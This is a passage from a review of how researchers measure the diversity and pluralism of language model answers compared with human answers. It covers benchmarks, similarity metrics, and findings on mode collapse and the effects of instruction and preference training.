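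This method needs no new survey, but it depends on the language model that does the matching. In response to reviewers, Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of the model's decisions, which matched theirs 80% of the time. Most errors were lenient, counting an opinion as a match when it was on the same topic but subtly different. The researchers argue that this leniency doesn't affect comparisons between models because it applies to all of them. But it may not apply equally, since a model that writes vague, general answers could gain more from it than one that takes clear positions.

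Mundada and colleagues haven't tested whether people see answers with higher coverage as more pluralistic. They say raters would need to know every view in the crowd, which is hard to arrange. The Overton benchmark avoids this problem by asking people who hold each view.

PluralEval can also count the views expressed across several answers to the same question. One reviewer objected that users see only one answer, so coverage should be averaged over single answers. That is fair if the goal is for each user to see several views. For distributional pluralism, counting across answers is better because it credits Model B with both of the town's views. But the result depends on the number of runs, since a model that rarely answers "a park" may not give that answer in a small sample. Once both views appear, that model gets the same score as Model B, so evaluators must also compare how often each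 view occurs.

### Topics mentioned and overall perspectives

A model can make all the points people make and still combine them in the same way every time. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, test for this with Goodreads reviews of 100 books. They split 1,000 human reviews of each book into sentences and use embeddings to group sentences that make similar points, which they call aspects. They then group whole reviews by their mix of aspects, and call these groups perspectives. Finally, they measure how many of these aspects and perspectives appear in a separate set of human reviews and in models' reviews.

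With prompts that asked the models to write as different invented people, coverage was:

| Source of reviews | Aspects covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 38.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 75.6% | 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.5% | 50.4% |
| Other human reviews | – | 97.6% |

The models rank in exactly the opposite order in the two columns. Gemini covered almost every aspect but the fewest perspectives. An evaluator who checked only which aspects appeared would conclude that Gemini captured nearly the full range of opinion. Even among aspects, rare ones appeared less often than in human reviews.

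Some of the gap in perspectives may come from differences in review length. Majer and colleagues define a perspective by the share of a review devoted to each aspect, but describe grouping the reviews by counts. Grouping by counts can separate a long review from a short one even if they have the same emphasis. People's reviews probably vary more in length than a model's do. Repeating the analysis with shares would show how much of the gap is due to length.

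The groups of sentences were mostly coherent. Given four sentences from one group and one from another, a language model found the odd one out 72% to 95% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But one group contained both "Definitely worth reading" and a complaint from a reader who couldn't see why the book was on so many lists.

### Do answers to different questions fit together?

A model can match the population on every question separately and still represent no plausible group of people. Suppose the town also asks whether to raise taxes to pay for the project, and 60% say yes. Housing supporters are more likely to agree:

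| | Yes to the tax | No to the tax |
|---|---|---|
| **Housing** | 50% | 10% |
| **A park** | 10% | 30% |

The correlation between the two answers is 0.58. A model that answered the two questions independently would match the 60% on each, but its correlation would be 0. In that model, 24% of the simulated residents would favor housing and oppose the tax, compared with 10% of the real residents.

In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) measures whether a model's answers to different questions correlate the way people's do. He uses 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. He treats each conversation with a model as one respondent and calculates the correlation between the answers to every pair of questions. His self-correlation distance summarizes how far the model's correlations are from people's.

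The self-correlation distance between the populations of two countries was 0.64 to 0.95. Between four small models and people in the United States, it was 1.17 to 2.13. Mistral 7B had the best average answers. When it reasoned before answering, its averages were about as close to Americans' as those of some other Western countries, but its self-correlation distance was 1.62, above the range for countries. Its answers were more strongly correlated with one another than people's are, so it seems to have produced respondents with unusually consistent beliefs.

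A small number of runs can exaggerate the distance between the model's correlations and people's, because a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.1 with 100 runs, compared with 0.03 for 1,200 people. To allow for this, an evaluator can compare the model with an equally small random sample of people. A model that always gives the same answer has no correlations to measure.

Libovický used numerical answers. For free text, the evaluator would first have to sort the answers by the view they express, and sorting mistakes would affect the correlations.

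### Errors these measurements inherit

Comparing whole sets of answers doesn't correct for an encoder that gives opposite views similar embeddings. The earlier encoder gave "We should build housing there" and "We should not build housing there" a similarity of 0.98. If residents split evenly between the two and a model always supported housing, the model would omit the opinion of half the residents, but MMD² would be only about 0.01 with plain cosine. It would be about 0.1 with a Gaussian kernel at v = 0.1, and 0.5 with exact matching of opinions. The collision ratio and MAUVE have the same weakness when they use embeddings.

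A small set of reference answers can also miss a rare view, and the evaluator may then count a model's accurate version of that view as an error. Running the model more times can't fix this, because the shortage is in the human answers.

The evaluator also has to choose whose views count. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a benchmark can measure coverage only of the views its collection method can reveal. The Overton benchmark reflects English-speaking adults in the United States, while PluralEval's dataset reflects Reddit users, a group with a higher share of men than the general population. Both can be useful, but a high score on either isn't evidence that a model represents people in general. Wu and Bodhwani also ask evaluators to record who judged each view to be reasonable, since those people determine the range of views that Overton coverage measures.

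### What a sound report should contain

A reader needs enough detail to tell repetition, missing views and wrong proportions apart. A sound report should include:

- The reference population, how the evaluator recruited people from it, how many answered each question and who decided which views to include.
- The exact questions, the model's version and settings, and the number of runs. Libovický recommends at least 100 runs, and found that always taking the most likely token gave misleading results.
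- The encoder, kernel and kernel width, with a test on reversals and paraphrases of the actual reference answers.
- The model's self-similarity, its reference similarity and people's self-similarity for each question, as well as any combined score.
- The views the model expressed, how often it expressed each one, and which human views it never expressed.
- The same measurements for a second group of people, as large as the model's sample, to show what a good result looks like.
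- Separate ratings of quality, because a model that matches people's answers will also reproduce their bad ones.
- Margins of error that allow for the choice of people and questions as well as for variation between runs.

Few evaluators will have the budget for all of these measurements. If they already have several human answers to each question, the cheapest addition is to run the model several times on each question and report the self-similarity of its answers beside that of the human answers. This needs no new raters and would reveal the problems with Models A and C. The next priority is to read a sample of both sets of answers and count the views by hand, since a model's answers may have the right amount of variety but still express the wrong views.

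## What have such measurements found about current models?

Most studies find that a language model's answers to an open-ended question closely resemble one another, and the few that include human answers usually find more variety among people. There are exceptions, and some of the best-known figures come from studies with no human comparison.

### How much does one model repeat itself?

The most cited figures come from Infinity-Chat, the dataset with 25 human ratings per answer. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer 100 of its questions 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. The cosine similarity among a model's answers to the same question exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

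Jiang and colleagues did not compare these answers with human answers to the same questions. Their only reference point is the similarity of randomly paired answers, which was between 0.1 and 0.2, and they caution that it is "not a matched baseline" for answers to the same question.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter baseline than random pairs. They took answers from 43 of the original project's models and measured the similarity of pairs that answer the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea, and 0.72 when a clustering program did. A similarity of 0.8 is 78% of the way from random pairs (0.11) to identical answers (1), but only 33% of the way from 0.70 to 1.

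Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8. In Infinity-Chat, 61% of same-question pairs scored that high, even with a sampling method designed to increase variety. The models therefore repeat ideas, but much of their similarity comes from answering the same question. The stricter floor is itself based on model answers, so if models share a style when they answer a given question, it would be too high for judging them against people.

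Counting ideas doesn't require an encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 2,150 answers to Jiang and colleagues' request for a metaphor involving time, and 90% used a river. When 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI got almost the same prompt, 81% of their answers did. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity, so human answers might also be concentrated. Across all 12 topics, the newer models' average self-similarity was 0.805, which suggests that they repeat themselves about as much as the older ones.

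Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether rewording the prompt helps, for instance by telling the model it is a poet who avoids clichés. The rewordings spread the answers out in embedding space. With the most effective ones, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the share of answers that could not be classified roughly doubled. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

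### Comparisons with people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes the human comparison that Infinity-Chat lacks, with about three people answering each prompt. Two people's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.657. Of the 253 possible pairs among the study's 23 models, 245 scored higher than that. The eight exceptions all involved one of two very small models that often wrote incoherent text in languages other than English. By this encoder's measure, different models therefore give more similar answers than different people do.

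In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested whether simulated people differ from one another in a stable way. They used data from an earlier psychology experiment in which people chose the color they associated with each of 199 words, twice. If one person's two choices are as far apart as the choices of two different people, everyone may be unsure in the same way. If each person is consistent but people disagree, the population contains real differences.

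In the town example, Model B could match the overall split by answering "housing" for 60% of simulated residents and "a park" for the rest. But if it drew a new answer each time it was asked, the same simulated resident might want housing the first time and a park the next.

Murthy and colleagues scored the gap between these two kinds of variation. They tested ten fairly small models, each with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). People scored 15.82, and all eight models that gave enough usable answers scored lower. The comparison isn't exact, since people clicked on one of 88 color chips while the models wrote color codes. The score also measures only the size of the gap, not its direction, so random noise can raise it. This may partly explain why putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question raised the models' scores more than describing a person did.

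Their other test used questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. They used the answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of each word. People scored 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored far lower, though a few reached the human level. The models also generally did not show more disagreement about politicians than about animals.

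*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) used training data as another baseline. It gave open models the beginnings of texts and compared their continuations with those in the data. The models' continuations varied less in all three model families, with every sampling method. This is evidence that models lose variety present in their training data, but that data doesn't represent a defined group of people, and continuing a text is a different task from answering a question.

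### A model can describe variety that it doesn't produce

A model can give a narrow range of answers even when it can produce others. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time. When they told it to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, it answered A every time, and when they swapped the percentages, it answered B.

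Raising the temperature can't fix this. If g is the gap between the model's internal scores for two options, the odds of the leading option at temperature T are:

odds = e^(g/T)

On some tasks, g was above 14. For a g of 14, getting odds of 70 to 30 would require a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or about 16.5. The highest available setting is 2, which would still give odds of about 1,100 to 1.

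GPT-4o did much better when Jang and colleagues asked it to write out the whole distribution in one reply than when they asked for one answer at a time. The average error, measured as the share of answers that would have to move to another option, was 0.03 for the whole distribution and 0.43 to 0.52 across eight prompts that asked for single answers. This gap is partly due to the test's design, because the instructions included the target percentages and the model could repeat them. The survey test described earlier is stronger evidence of the gap, since GPT-4o had to estimate public opinion itself. For applications that need separate answers, shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls can help, as this reduced the error of the pooled survey answers by 21%.

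Jang and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests:

| Model family | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

In a fourth family, OLMo 2, the error rose at every stage of this training, from 0.24 to 0.44. More training in general doesn't seem to be the cause, because a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code but no instruction tuning had an error of 0.17.

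### Preference training can increase useful variety

Training on preferences between answers also tends to reduce variety. In tests by Murthy and colleagues, models trained this way generally scored lower for variety than similar models without such training, though the Gemma models were a partial exception.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion by counting only variety among answers that are good enough to use. They wrote 108 programming tasks that specify the input but leave open what the program should do with it. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two valid programs counted as different if their outputs differed. For 100 story prompts, they used GPT-4.1 mini to judge the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories.

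Models with preference training produced more of this useful variety on both kinds of task, even though they often looked less varied on measures that ignore quality. On the programming tasks, their valid programs were less varied than those from other models, but they produced so many more valid programs that the total variety was higher.

This is encouraging for someone who wants many usable ideas, but it doesn't show that the models match people, because the study has no human baseline. The story results also depend on GPT-4.1 mini's ratings, which would give an advantage to models trained on preferences if they favor polished writing.

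### Fine-tuning on human answers

Skobelev and colleagues made the comparison with people directly. They tested four small models on questions from three large surveys, the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a demographic group, and the researchers read off the model's probability for each answer option. They then computed the collision ratio, which is above 1 when a model's answers are more alike than people's. These are the median ratios before any extra training:

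| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Three of the models show clear mode collapse, while Qwen3.5 2B looks almost perfect. Even so, for every model and survey, matching the group's real answers would typically have required moving at least 32% of the probability to other options.

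The researchers then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on people's survey answers. After about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. With the full dataset, the typical share of probability on the wrong options fell to between 6% and 11%. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5 2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it returned to near 1.

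The result from Skobelev and colleagues is compatible with the finding that instruction tuning narrows a model's answers. Instruction tuning teaches a model to give good responses, whereas they trained theirs on many different people's answers to the same questions. Their survey questions were multiple choice, however, so the result may not carry over to free text.

Their other human dataset, which is closer to open-ended writing, contains programs that people submitted to solve coding problems. The researchers compared the programs by their structure. The two Gemma models again wrote programs that were too alike, but both Qwen models wrote programs that were too varied (over-dispersion). The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved the ratios of all four models closer to 1.

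Some of the extra variety in the Qwen models' programs may come from mistakes. All the human programs in the comparison had passed the site's tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python. A fairer comparison would leave out model programs that give wrong results.

### How one model can look both diverse and repetitive

These findings can all be true at once because the studies define variety differently. Suppose a base model answers the town's question with "housing" 30% of the time, "a park" 30% of the time and a different piece of gibberish each time in the remaining 40%. After training, it answers "housing" 80% of the time and "a park" 20%:

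| | Before training | After training | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers differ | 82% | 32% | 48% |
| Two acceptable answers differ | 50% | 32% | 48% |
| Two answers are both acceptable and different | 18% | 32% | 48% |
| Collision ratio | 0.35 | 1.31 | 1 |

An evaluator's conclusion about the effect of training would depend on which row they reported. The first row shows that training removed most of the model's variety, while the third, which is close to how Shypula and colleagues score stories, shows that training nearly doubled it. The collision ratio shows over-dispersion before training and mode collapse after it.

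The details of a definition can matter as much. The pairwise score that Shypula and colleagues define for programs also counts two answers as different when only one of them is valid. In this example, that rule would raise the base model from 18% to 66% and put it back ahead.

The choice of baseline also affects how high a similarity score seems. A self-similarity of 0.8 is very high compared with that of random pairs, but only moderate compared with that of different ideas on the same question.

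### Are newer models more alike?

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) looked for a trend across 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the 100 Infinity-Chat questions once and took the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses for everyday objects. They grouped the models by release date into nine periods and compared answers from different providers within each period.

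The average distance between answers (1 minus their cosine similarity) fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the Infinity-Chat questions, and from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the creativity test. To check that no single model was responsible, the researchers recalculated the trend 1,000 times with a random model from each provider, and it was downward every time.

The first decline is small, and the second may be due to list length. Patel and colleagues turned each model's whole list of uses into one embedding. A longer list averages over more ideas, so if newer models write longer lists, their embeddings could become more alike without any change in the ideas. The study also can't show whether individual models have become more repetitive, because it used one answer per question.

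Qiu and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from each of 15 open models released from 2024 to 2026, which let them test trends both within and between models. They used 25 measures of content and style. Within models, 22 measures changed significantly, and 17 of those showed answers becoming more alike. Between models, 21 changed significantly, and 14 of those showed answers becoming less alike.

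Different models' answers were 10% closer in content in 2026 than in 2024 when measured with whole-answer embeddings, but 10% further apart when measured with sentence-by-sentence matching, which agreed better with people's judgments of meaning. The evidence that individual models increasingly repeat themselves is therefore stronger than the evidence that different models are becoming more alike. The models in this comparison were fairly small, though, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

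### Ratings and variety in the same texts

Showing that people can like texts more while the texts become less varied requires measuring both on the same texts. Doshi and Hauser (2024) did this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, where 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. Some wrote unaided, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

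Stories by writers with access to five ideas were rated 8.1% higher for novelty than unaided stories and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included suitability for the audience and the chance of publication. Raters also enjoyed them more. But the embeddings of these stories were closer to the average of the other stories in their group, by 0.7 points on a 100-point scale. Stories by writers with access to one idea were closer by 0.9 points. These shifts are small, though the unaided stories spanned only about 8 points.

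An evaluator who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the model's ideas made the stories more original, and each story may well have seemed more original to a reader who hadn't seen the others. The experiment is the clearest evidence here that ratings and variety can move in opposite directions. But it studied people who borrowed ideas from a 2023 model, so it doesn't measure how varied a model's own answers are.

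Shypula and colleagues measured quality and variety on the same outputs, but used automatic checks instead of human raters. Skobelev and colleagues compared the variety and distribution of model answers with those of human answers, but used no ratings. Infinity-Chat has human ratings for some of its model answers, so researchers could use it to test whether the most typical answers are also the best liked.

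None of these studies reports all three of reference similarity, human ratings and variety relative to human answers for the same set of model answers. Collecting human answers to the 50 rated Infinity-Chat questions would fill this gap, but it may be difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers online but left it out of their results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.
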